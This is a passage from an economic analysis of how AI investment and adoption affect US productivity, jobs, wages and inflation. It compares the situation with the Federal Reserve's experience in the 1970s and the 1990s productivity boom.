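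The remaining differences come mostly from how many tasks AI can do at a profit and how quickly firms adopt it. In the ECB scenarios, faster adoption alone roughly doubles the gain. Studies in which AI also speeds up research estimate much larger gains. Others argue that tasks that are hard to automate will hold back the rest, as the property valuation held back the loan.

Several of the lower estimates rely on judgements from 2023 or 2024 about what AI could do, which now look too cautious. But better models don't remove the other obstacles, so 0.5 points a year seems a reasonable guess for the next decade, though high for 2026. Even if AI were already adding that much to US supply, this would offset only about half of its likely effect on demand, since data centres (after subtracting imports) and the wealth effect each seem to add around half a point to growth.

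### The latest productivity figures

Output per hour at US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. Output grew at the same rate, and hours worked did not change. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

A single quarter reveals little about the trend in productivity growth. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reported growth of only 2.1% in the second quarter. Third-quarter growth had first been estimated at 3.6%. The first figure for the year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

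Revisions can also lower growth figures. In January 2026, The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, reported that US productivity had grown at a rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. Yet BLS described the 4.9% for the third quarter of 2026 as the highest since 2020, so it must have lowered the 2025 figure by then.

Statisticians calculate output per hour by dividing spending by prices to get output, then dividing output by hours worked. Revisions are common because spending, prices and hours worked are all prone to error, as Klein (2026) points out in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*. For instance, if the software price index overstates inflation, measured productivity is too low.

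Averages over several years are more informative. The periods below overlap and the measures differ slightly, but both comparisons show an improvement.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| BLS, nonfarm business: 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| BLS, nonfarm business: end of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| BLS, nonfarm business: end of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| San Francisco Fed, business: 2005–2022 | 1.5% |
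| San Francisco Fed, business: early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% |

The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) shows that American productivity has clearly recovered from the weak 2010s, but its growth since 2019 is only slightly above the average since 1947.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity so far, and that the recent pick-up probably has causes older than generative AI. But they expect the effects to be large and lasting eventually. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

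A pick-up caused by AI should be strongest in the industries that use AI most. According to the Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American research organisation, those are information, financial services and professional services, while mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants use it least. The information sector fits the pattern. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than the whole economy's.

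But the information sector also sells AI, since it includes software publishers and companies that rent out computing power. Data centres need few staff, so the sector's output per hour can rise sharply when customers buy more AI, whether or not those customers become more productive. The sector is also too small to account for much of the national pick-up. If an industry with 2% of all working hours raises its productivity growth by five percentage points, national productivity growth rises by about 0.1 points. Manufacturing has far more workers, and its productivity fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter.

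Euro area productivity has been weaker. In July, Lane described its growth as "still relatively sluggish", although he cited one study in which EU firms that adopted AI became 4% more productive. That study attributed the gain to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker.

### Productivity, wages and prices

Productivity affects inflation mainly through unit labour costs, which are what firms pay in wages and benefits for each unit they produce:

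growth in unit labour costs ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in output per hour

American hourly pay rose by 4.2% in the year to the third quarter and output per hour by 2.4%, so unit labour costs rose by 1.8%. If productivity had grown by 1.5%, as in the 2010s, unit labour costs would have risen by 2.7%. An increase of 1.8% is easier to reconcile with a 2% inflation target than one of 2.7%.

But firms don't have to pass lower costs on to customers. At non-financial corporations, unit labour costs fell by 0.8% over the year while profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%, according to BLS. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Much of the productivity gain in 2026 therefore seems to have gone to profits. By Lane's reasoning, that would also restrain demand.

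### More equipment and harder work

Output per hour can rise even if nobody finds a better way of working. RAND, an American research organisation, divides its growth into three parts:

growth in output per hour = labour quality + capital deepening + TFP growth

Labour quality rises when workers become more educated or experienced. Capital deepening depends on how fast equipment per hour grows and on capital's share of income. If equipment per hour grows by 3% and capital earns a third of income, capital deepening adds one percentage point to growth in output per hour. An investment boom can therefore raise output per hour while TFP stays flat.

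The boom can also shift work towards industries where output per hour is already high. Suppose 90 people outside technology each produce $50 an hour and 10 people in technology each produce $150, for an average of $60. If two people move into technology, the average rises 3.3% to $62, even though neither sector has become more productive. If the boom ends and they move back, the gain disappears.

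TFP is a better measure of efficiency, but it also rises when firms are busy. A restaurant with the same cooks and ovens serves more meals on a full night than on a quiet one. The cooks work harder for each paid hour, and nobody records the extra effort. In a boom, this more intensive use of the same cooks and ovens looks like better technology.

The San Francisco Fed publishes a TFP series for the US business sector that tries to correct for this. Its economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital from output growth, allowing for changes in the quality of workers and the mix of equipment. They then subtract an estimate of utilisation, which covers how hard employees work and how many hours a week firms run their machines. Nobody observes effort directly, so they infer it from hours per worker, because firms that lengthen their employees' hours are probably also getting more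 out of each hour.

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page, last updated on 10 August 2026, covers the year to the second quarter. Its figures make it possible to divide that year's growth in output per hour as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Capital deepening and labour quality | +0.9 |
| Harder use of workers and machines | +1.5 |
| TFP after adjusting for utilisation | −0.4 |
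| Total growth in output per hour | +2.0 |

On these estimates, American businesses became slightly less efficient in the year when AI investment boomed. All the growth in output per hour came from equipping workers better and using people and machines harder. Firms can't keep increasing effort for long, so working existing capacity harder offers little further protection against inflation.

The adjusted figures swing too much to reflect changes in technology alone, from growth at an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 to a fall of 2.19% in the second quarter of 2026. The method may also exaggerate utilisation if, for example, firms give existing staff longer hours because they are reluctant to hire. The page predates the third quarter of 2026, when output per hour jumped.

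The BLS's own annual TFP series doesn't adjust for utilisation. It grew by 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2024, according to *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* (2026), a Wichita Liberty blog post on the March release. Efficiency growth also slowed on this measure as AI investment surged.

*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by San Francisco Fed economists Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, uses a statistical model that assumes productivity growth switches between a high and a low trend, each of which can last for years. The model estimates a 57% probability that growth was on the high trend at the end of 2025 based on output per hour, but only 21% based on adjusted total factor productivity. Abdelrahman and Foerster are still cautiously optimistic because the two measures also diverged early in the 1990s technology boom.

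### The productivity J-curve

Weak TFP could also reflect the early stage of a successful technology. AI requires investment in retraining and reorganisation, but most of the cost isn't recorded as investment in the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in 2021 that such unrecorded investment can make measured productivity fall before it rises, a pattern they called the productivity J-curve.

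Take a firm whose 100 workers make 100 units a year:

1. In the first two years, ten workers redesign the firm's processes around AI, and the other 90 make 90 units. Statisticians see 100 workers and 90 units, so measured productivity is 10% lower. If they counted the redesign as investment worth ten units a year, there would be no fall.
2. In year three, all 100 workers return to production. With the new processes they make 115 units. Measured productivity is 15% higher than at the start and 28% higher than the year before.
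3. Some of this is a return on the 20 units the firm gave up. If it needs 25% a year to cover interest and the ageing of its new processes, that return is five units. The true gain in efficiency is about 10%.

The statistics understate the firm's progress at first and overstate it later, because they don't count the redesign as output while the firm is investing in it or as capital once it starts to raise production. A central bank could wrongly conclude from the first two years that AI doesn't work, or from the 28% jump in year three that a new trend has begun.

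Hidden output, such as retrained staff, doesn't help lower inflation while it stays hidden, because customers can't buy it. In the first two years they have only 90 units to buy instead of 100. The J-curve is therefore a reason to expect lower inflation later and possibly higher inflation now.

The recent fall in adjusted TFP fits the J-curve, but it would also be expected if AI had done little for productivity and firms were just busy. Productivity statistics alone can't distinguish these explanations until the gains arrive or fail to. Evidence on how much firms spend on reorganisation would help more, and the European survey suggests that many have barely begun to reorganise.

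### Do countries that were ready for AI grow faster?

The July Bulletin reports one sign that the gains may already have begun. Aldasoro and colleagues found that, across 19 advanced economies, labour productivity grew faster from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 in those with higher scores on the 2023 AI preparedness index.

The index predates the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, so that growth cannot have raised the scores. But the index measures conditions that also help productivity in other ways. Its four parts are digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policies, innovation and openness to trade, and regulation and ethics. A country with good schools, fast networks and sensible rules would probably have grown faster even without AI.

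The annex mentions no adjustment for other differences between the countries that could affect productivity, such as their dependence on imported energy. With only 19 countries, one or two could noticeably change the result. The United States, for instance, has both a high score and an investment boom, which raises output per hour by giving workers more capital, even if firms use AI poorly.

The Bulletin doesn't report a comparison of the same scores with productivity growth before 2022. If productivity was already growing faster in well-prepared countries then, generative AI could not be the reason.

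Gambacorta and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the Bulletin, used a stronger method in December 2025. They compared industries within countries, using data on 16 industries in 56 economies. If AI raises growth, industries that are highly exposed to it, such as finance, should do especially well in countries that are ready for it. In simplified form, their equation is:

growth of an industry in a country = β × (country's preparedness × industry's exposure) + industry's earlier size + country effect + industry effect

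The country effect removes anything that raises growth in all of a country's industries, such as good government or a general boom, and the industry effect removes anything that helps an industry in every country. This leaves only β, the extra growth of exposed industries in prepared countries, as evidence that AI affects growth.

The estimate of β was positive and statistically significant. When preparedness rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries), growth in a highly exposed industry rose by about two percentage points more than in one with little exposure. The margin of error was wide, from roughly 0.2 to 3.8 points. Controlling for industrial robot use barely changed the result.

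But the study covers only one year of growth, from 2022 to 2023, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In a McKinsey survey in April 2023, only a third of companies regularly used generative AI in any part of their business. An extra two percentage points of growth seems too much to come from such limited use. Finance and other exposed industries may have done well in prepared countries for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or the recovery from the pandemic. Repeating the test on a year before 2022 would help rule these out, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

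The researchers also measured value added, which is an industry's output minus the materials and services it buys. An industry can raise its value added by hiring more people, without becoming more productive. The exposure scores come from American industries, so the researchers had to assume that a bank in Nepal is as exposed to AI as one in New York.

They then estimated the effect on whole countries. Growth rose by 0.6 percentage points more in the average advanced economy than in Cambodia, where the effect was smallest, and by 0.4 points more in the average emerging economy. A newer calculation in the Bulletin's annex lowers these figures to 0.42 and 0.24. Luxembourg and Hong Kong gain most because they have large financial sectors. All these figures are relative to Cambodia, and the method cannot measure how much AI added to growth there, so a central bank can't use them to work out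 how far its own country's potential output has risen.

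## What jobs data and company statements show

AI could lower inflation through the job market even without making the economy more productive. People who lose their jobs spend less, and people who fear losing them may save more and accept smaller pay rises. Evidence for this is limited so far. American employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do, but there is little sign of wider job losses, and the recent slowdown in pay growth has other possible causes.

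### How job losses lower inflation

Suppose a company replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 a year with software that costs $49,000. The company saves only $1,000, so it has little room to cut prices. But the clerk now lives on benefits and savings and spends perhaps $20,000 less. The software supplier gains income, but its owners probably spend less of it than the clerk did. Total demand falls, although the economy can still produce as much as before.

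Fear of losing a job could affect far more people than job losses do. If all American households saved an extra 1% of their income, total demand would fall by about two-thirds of a percent. With the Phillips-curve slope of 0.2 from the earlier example, inflation would fall by about 0.13 percentage points over a year. Inflation would fall further if worried workers settled for a 3% pay rise instead of holding out for 4%, because their employers' costs would grow more slowly.

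This kind of disinflation leaves workers idle, so the case for cutting interest rates is stronger than when higher productivity lowers inflation.

### What companies tell investors

Nearly 80% of firms indicated plans to automate more of their production and replace labour in recent earnings calls, where executives discuss quarterly results with investors. Aldasoro and colleagues cite this figure in the July Bulletin from unpublished work by Kansal and Rungcharoenkitkul, who used a large language model to classify the calls. The category behind the figure covers any "actual or potential reduction in labour input due to AI or automation".

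That broad category could include a retailer with new warehouse robots, or a bank whose chatbot might one day answer some customers' questions. The Bulletin does not report how often the model misclassified a call, or how many jobs the companies expected to cut. Executives also have a reason to sound ambitious, because investors like lower costs.

Companies say much less about results. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) describes a similar analysis of 490,000 transcripts, in which about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity were about future gains. Morgan Stanley found that only a quarter of S&P 500 companies mentioned a quantifiable effect of AI in early 2026, up from 13% a year earlier, according to Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026).

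Surveys that ask executives for numerical estimates suggest small job cuts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) reports on a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms said AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. On average, firms expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. AI News reported that American executives expected a 1.2% reduction, which would be roughly two million jobs if it applied to the whole country. Firms could easily make a cut of that size over three years by not replacing people who leave. But the survey came out in February, and executives may expect larger cuts now that the models are more capable.

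### Employment in exposed industries

Aldasoro and colleagues also found that US employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in industries with high exposure to AI than in those with low exposure. They say this gap opened between the third quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but their chart starts in the third quarter of 2024, so it may have opened in one year. The gap is small over either period. If the exposed industries employed half of all workers and AI caused the whole gap, total employment would be 0.4% lower, before counting anyone who found work elsewhere.

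They measured exposure by the share of data scientists among an industry's workers. This identifies industries that analyse a lot of data, such as finance and software, but not necessarily those where AI can replace people. Call centres may employ no data scientists, yet the Bulletin lists them among the places with early signs of displacement. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, which could produce the same gap. Besides exposure, the comparison accounts only for differences in the industries' initial size.

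The BIS annual report adds that productivity grew faster in the exposed industries. That would be expected if AI were replacing workers, but also if companies were cutting staff they had never needed.

Large-scale job losses should also change the mix of occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale looked for such a change in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market, as Brookings reported.

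### Young workers

The clearest change is among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest:

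0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. The gap opened mainly because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

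Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Their February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argues that higher interest rates are not a good explanation for the gap.

Meng and Chen (2026), two researchers at New York University, tested the pattern on public data in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They measured how far employment in exposed industries had fallen behind employment in other industries, first for young workers and then for older ones. By the end of 2025, the difference between the two age groups was about 16%. The same calculation for the same industries gave 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and 18% for the 2008–09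 recession and its aftermath. Generative AI did not exist then, so the pattern alone cannot prove that AI is responsible. In a separate household survey, the estimate for the recent period was 12% with one method and only 2% with another.

But there has been no recession this time, and older workers in exposed industries have not lost jobs as they did in the earlier episodes, so AI is a plausible partial cause. However, a company that stops hiring for any other reason would also mostly affect young people, because they are the ones looking for a first job.

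Studies that track which firms adopted AI have reached different results on jobs for junior workers. Meng and Chen cite work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which adopting firms slowed junior hiring, and work by Baird and colleagues in which firms that adopted Microsoft's Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline in early-career employment specific to adopters.

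Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, the effect on inflation would be small. Suppose young people in exposed jobs would otherwise hold 3% of all jobs and earn two-thirds of average pay. The gap would then remove about 0.6% of all jobs and 0.4% of all wages, or roughly 0.2% of GDP. If losing spending worth 1% of GDP lowers inflation by 0.2 percentage points over a year, this loss would lower it by 0.04 points, and by less if many of these people found other work.

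### Unemployment and pay

In their broadest comparison, Aldasoro and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025, unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points in countries that score high on the AI preparedness index and stayed flat in those that score low. Other factors may have contributed to this gap. Central banks had raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, which slows hiring with a delay, and economic conditions differed between countries. For instance, Germany counts as well prepared in the Bulletin's *Online annex* and Spain does not, but German manufacturers were also struggling with expensive energy and weak exports while Spain had a tourism boom.

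The United States is among the best-prepared countries, but its unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, compared with an average of about 3.6% in 2023. *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers nevertheless cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

The workforce is shrinking, so unemployment can fall even while jobs disappear. The workforce lost about 178,000 people in November and a million over the year. Lichtenberg cites a Dallas Fed estimate that the economy needed about 250,000 new jobs a month in 2023 to keep unemployment steady, but only 10,000 by July 2025 and slightly below zero by the end of that year. The Dallas Fed attributes the drop to lower immigration. Weak job growth and low unemployment are therefore both poor evidence of whether AI is destroying jobs.

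Slow pay growth is a stronger hint of disinflation. Average hourly earnings rose by 3% in the year to November, the slowest increase since May 2021, while prices rose by 3.7%. (The 4.2% rise in hourly pay in the productivity statistics covers a slightly earlier period and includes benefits.) Pay normally grows faster when unemployment is as low as 4%, so workers may have lost some bargaining power.

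It is less clear that AI is the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted to AI by changing how many people they employ, not base pay. If fear of AI were holding wages down, base pay should have weakened most in jobs exposed to AI. Low hiring is a simpler explanation. People often get their largest pay rises when they change employers, and workers who can't find another job have little leverage to ask for a raise.

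### Do job fears raise saving?

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 71% of Americans feared that AI would cause permanent job losses, according to the news aggregator Briefly. But people can expect AI to destroy jobs in general without expecting to lose their own. American employees who were asked the questions from the executive survey expected AI to increase employment at their own firms by 0.5% over three years. People with that view have little reason to build up savings.

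The American saving rate was 4.1% in October, still low by historical standards, which is hard to reconcile with widespread fear among workers. But the wealth effect could be masking some precautionary saving by those who are worried. A better test would be whether people in exposed occupations save more than others with similar incomes and wealth.

Aldasoro and colleagues compared 24 countries and found that consumption tended to fall as a share of GDP between late 2023 and late 2025 in those with higher AI preparedness. Fearful households spending less could cause this, but so could an investment boom. If consumption is 60 in an economy of 100 and companies invest 2 more, consumption's share falls to 58.8% even though nobody has cut back. The BIS economists prefer the investment explanation, which seems right given how much companies were spending.

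### Jobs that the boom creates

Data centres also create jobs, which partly offsets the losses. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that American manufacturers, helped by AI investment, added 13,000 jobs in November, and construction companies added 8,000. Not all the construction jobs were on data centres, and some builders had probably moved from housing.

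If $100 billion of the $260 billion that Americans spend each year on data centres and related factories pays for work done in the country, and the average worker produces about $200,000 a year, the spending would support roughly 500,000 jobs. That is 0.3% of employment, about half the number of young people's jobs missing in the earlier example. Electricians and engineers earn more than new graduates, so the difference in workers' spending would be smaller than the difference in jobs. But many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

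### When the unemployed cannot fill the vacancies

A graduate who cannot find a programming job is no help to a builder who needs an electrician, so a mismatch of skills makes unemployment last longer. A standard formula gives the unemployment rate that results once the flows in and out of work balance:

unemployment rate = job-loss rate ÷ (job-loss rate + job-finding rate)

If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 24% of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 24), or 4%. If poorer matching between workers and jobs reduces the job-finding rate to 19%, it settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. The extra unemployment does little to restrain wages, because employers still have to outbid each other for the few people with the right skills. The natural rate of unemployment, which is the rate consistent with stable inflation, has therefore risen by about one percentage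 point.

A central bank that still believed the natural rate of unemployment was 4% would overestimate slack in the labor market by one percentage point. Under Okun's law, a common rule of thumb, an extra point of unemployment corresponds to an output gap of about −2%. With a coefficient of 0.5 on the gap, Taylor's rule would give an interest rate one percentage point too low. The bank would expect rising unemployment to reduce inflation, but its low interest rate would push inflation up.

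It is doubtful whether AI has already made it harder to match workers with jobs. Economists usually look for worse matching in the Beveridge curve, which plots job vacancies against unemployment. Vacancies normally fall as unemployment rises, but when matching gets worse, the whole curve shifts outwards, with more unemployment for any given number of vacancies. Aldasoro and colleagues compared seven well-prepared countries with seven others in 2024 and 2025 and found a steeper curve in the well-prepared group. The Bulletin treats this as consistent with a skills mismatch, but the comparison does not support that argument. On a steeper curve, a fall in vacancies comes with a smaller rise in unemployment, and the annex itself links weaker matching to low preparedness.

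American figures on long-term unemployment fit the mismatch explanation better. About 28% of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks in November, the highest share outside a recession since 1950, according to Laura Ullrich of the Indeed Hiring Lab, whom Lichtenberg quotes. A mismatch would raise this share, but so would low hiring in general. A serious skills shortage should also have made average pay rise faster than 3%.

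The problem could become much larger in a recession. Lane warned in July that firms might then cut more jobs than usual because AI gives them a substitute for workers. Some of those jobs would not come back, and the central bank would have to estimate how much of the unemployment it could reverse by cutting interest rates.

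## What earlier productivity shifts taught central banks

US officials have misjudged the economy's potential output in both directions. After productivity growth slowed around 1970, they overestimated what the economy could produce and set interest rates too low. When productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, most officials at first underestimated potential output. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, did not, and he persuaded his colleagues to leave rates unchanged.

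### The 1970s: overestimated potential output

US output grew by 4.2% a year from 1950 to 1969, and government economists expected potential output to keep growing at about that pace. In 1970 they raised their estimate from 4% to 4.3%. Actual growth from 1970 to 1998 averaged 2.8%.

A Federal Reserve economist, Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, reconstructed the output gap as officials saw it in each quarter and compared it with estimates from 1999. In 1969 the official figures already showed about two percentage points too much slack. By 1975 the error was more than ten points. It had several causes:

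- Officials were slow to lower their estimate of potential growth. They cut it to 4% in 1974, 3.75% in 1976, 3.5% in 1977 and 3% in 1979.
- They assumed at the start of the decade that unemployment of 4% was consistent with stable inflation. Later estimates put that rate at about 6%. Economists then thought each point of unemployment corresponded to three points of output, so this mistake alone was worth about six points.
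- Early statistics made the recessions look deeper than they were. In 1975 this may have accounted for as much as five points of the error.

Taylor's rule moves the interest rate by half of any change in the output gap, so these errors would have made the recommended rate between one and more than five percentage points too low. Orphanides also worked out how much inflation such a mistake could sustain. Suppose the central bank believes the gap is −6% when it is really zero, and its inflation target is 2%. The rule stops stimulating the economy only when the two gap terms cancel out:

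0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × (−6) = 0, so inflation = 8%

The mistaken estimates influenced decisions. In August 1970 inflation was still above 4%, and the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee was split six to six on whether to ease policy further. One governor argued that output would still be 5.5–6% below potential the following spring, which he thought was not good enough, and the committee eased. Later estimates of the slack were much smaller.

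John Taylor had concluded instead that following his rule would have prevented the inflation of the 1970s, because it would have set interest rates consistently higher than they were. Orphanides showed that this is true only with revised data. With the figures available at the time, the rule would have set rates close to the actual ones.

*Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001) used the staff forecasts available to policymakers from 1966 to 1995 and found that the Federal Reserve responded strongly to expected inflation both before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. The main change under Volcker was that the Fed reacted less to the output gap. Other economists, by contrast, blamed a weak response to expected inflation.

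Bad estimates probably don't fully explain the inflation. In 1976 the Federal Reserve kept its rate about two points above what the rule implied, as if it already knew that the government would cut its estimate of potential output by 4% the following January. Musalem (2026), the president of the St. Louis Fed, points out in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that officials also blamed oil shocks for the inflation. It took very high interest rates and a severe recession to bring inflation down.

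### 1996: Greenspan's deduction

In July 1996, Greenspan told Congress that unemployment had fallen to 5.3% but inflation remained subdued (Greenspan, 1996). The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve staff expected inflation to start rising if unemployment fell below 5.5–6%, and that a substantial minority of the rate-setting committee wanted to raise rates.

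Greenspan thought the official statistics understated productivity growth. His reasoning was based on unit labour costs, which rise when pay grows faster than output per hour. Official figures at the time showed output per hour growing by only 0.4% in the year to the third quarter of 1996. If pay was growing by 3.5% (an invented figure), unit labour costs were rising by 3.1%, and firms would have had to raise prices at about that rate or accept lower margins. But core inflation was drifting down and profits were strong. In September Greenspan told the committee that accelerating wages were compatible with such prices "only if productivity is indeed rising a lot faster than our statistics indicate" (Wolman, 2026, *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*).

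Revised figures supported him. Statisticians now estimate that output per hour grew by 2.5% that year, not 0.4%. They also raised their estimates for earlier years, partly because in 1999 they began to count software as investment. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) shows that average growth for 1989–95 was 0.89% in the figures available in September 1996, 1.40% in the February 2000 figures and 1.51% in the June 2026 figures.

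The economist Dean Baker argues that the real disagreement was about how low unemployment could go, not about faulty productivity statistics. If statisticians missed some output, they missed it in both actual and potential output, so the gap between the two stayed the same. Baker is largely right, but Greenspan also addressed unemployment, arguing that workers were not demanding large pay rises because they feared losing their jobs to automation. Pay also takes time to catch up when productivity accelerates, so unemployment can be unusually low for a while without raising firms' costs.

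The table gives official figures for the whole episode. The productivity growth figures are revised estimates from the early 2010s, inflation and unemployment are annual averages, and the policy rate is the target at the end of each year.

| | Productivity growth | Inflation (CPI) | Core inflation (CPI) | Unemployment | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 5.50% |
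| 1996 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 5.25% |
| 1997 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 5.50% |
| 1998 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 4.75% |
| 1999 | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.50% |
| 2000 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 6.50% |

Greenspan's judgement prevented rate increases in 1996, but it didn't lead to cuts. The Federal Reserve raised its rate by a quarter of a point in March 1997. Because inflation was falling, the inflation-adjusted rate rose to about 3% that year. The Fed cut rates in late 1998 because of Russia's default and the near-collapse of a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management.

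### The increases of 1999 and 2000

Al Broaddus, the president of the Richmond Fed, accepted that productivity might have accelerated but thought this was a reason to raise rates. From May 1997 he argued, as Goolsbee now does about AI, that people would spend their higher future incomes too early. Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King, two economists who worked with the Richmond Fed, said that if trend productivity growth rose by half a percentage point, inflation-adjusted interest rates would have to rise by at least as much.

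Broaddus was wrong about the timing. He voted against the committee's decisions in November and December 1997 because he expected inflation to rise, but it fell. By May 1999, though, Greenspan also thought demand was growing faster than productivity could support, and committee members were increasingly worried about spending by people who had made money on technology shares. Between June 1999 and May 2000, the Federal Reserve raised its rate six times, from 4.75% to 6.5%.

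It is hard to say whether those increases were right, because they may have prevented higher inflation but may also have made the 2001 slump worse. Core inflation rose only slightly in 2000, and much of the jump in overall inflation came from oil. Technology shares crashed, and the Federal Reserve cut its rate by half a point three times between 3 January and 20 March 2001, according to USINFO (2001). A recession began in March.

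Productivity was hard to judge even then. In September 1999 the economist Charles Plosser (1999) still doubted that the trend had changed, partly because the gains were concentrated in a few industries. *Strong productivity growth in 2000* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2001) gave the first official estimate for that year, 4.3%, which was the fastest growth since 1983. Later figures lowered it to 3.4%. The early statistics had therefore overstated growth in 2000, after understating it in 1996.

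The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) attributes the change in policy to a change in what people expected. Productivity gains surprised people in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade people were counting on more of them. In the paper's model, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster for ten years. During the surge, the interest rate should be about 0.75 points lower if the gains keep surprising people, but about 0.5 points higher if everyone expects them.

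### How well the 1990s fit AI

People who want lower interest rates in 2026, including Kevin Warsh, often cite Greenspan's decision, which Fortune (2026) also recounts. The best argument for the comparison is timing. American firms' investment in equipment began to grow rapidly in 1993. About three years later, growth in output per hour at non-financial corporations picked up, from an average of 1.9% a year in 1971–95 to 3.1% over the next four years. AI investment took off in 2023, so a similar delay would bring clear gains in 2026, and output per hour did jump in the third quarter of that year.

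Productivity may be growing faster in 2026 than the weak estimates suggest, since the 1996 estimates looked even worse before statisticians revised them. The job market also looks similar to that of the 1990s, with unemployment at about 4% and slow pay growth. Greenspan would have expected this combination if workers feared automation.

But his deduction doesn't work for 2026. In 1996 official productivity growth was too low to explain why prices were rising so slowly. In 2026 labour costs per unit of output were rising by 1.8% a year and core consumer prices by about 2.4%. These figures are consistent with each other, so there is no need to assume that statisticians have missed a productivity boom.

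Other conditions also differ, as the table shows. The budget figures are for the federal government's fiscal years.

| | Mid- to late 1990s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 3.0% in 1996, then falling | about 3.7% in the autumn |
| Core consumer price inflation | 2.7% in 1996 | about 2.4% in August |
| Policy rate minus core inflation | about 3% in 1997 | about 1.2% in August |
| Federal budget | small deficit in 1996, surplus from 1998 | deficit of almost 6% of GDP in 2025 |
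| Computer prices | falling rapidly | rising |
| Costs from abroad | strong dollar, cheap commodities | tariffs, expensive energy |

Core inflation is no higher than it was in 1996, which supports the comparison. Overall inflation is much higher because of the energy shock, and people notice their petrol and electricity bills, which core inflation excludes.

Other forces also held prices down during the 1990s boom, regardless of productivity. Musalem lists improving public finances, lower military spending after the Cold War, expanding world trade and a recession in Asia that made commodities cheaper. Oil cost only about $11 a barrel in December 1998. Greenspan's success may therefore owe something to luck. Most of these forces have since disappeared or reversed, so the AI boom lacks their benefit.

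The interest rate is lower too. The target range was still 3.50–3.75% in August 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* page. The St. Louis Fed warns against comparing inflation-adjusted rates across decades, because estimates of the neutral rate (r*) are lower now than in the 1990s. But Musalem said in May that the inflation-adjusted rate was below even the committee's estimate of its long-run neutral level.

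The closest match for 2026 is probably 1999, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. In 1996, few people expected a productivity boom, so few were spending in anticipation of one. Investors and companies now expect large gains from AI, and share prices are already supporting consumption.

### When uncertainty justifies smaller steps

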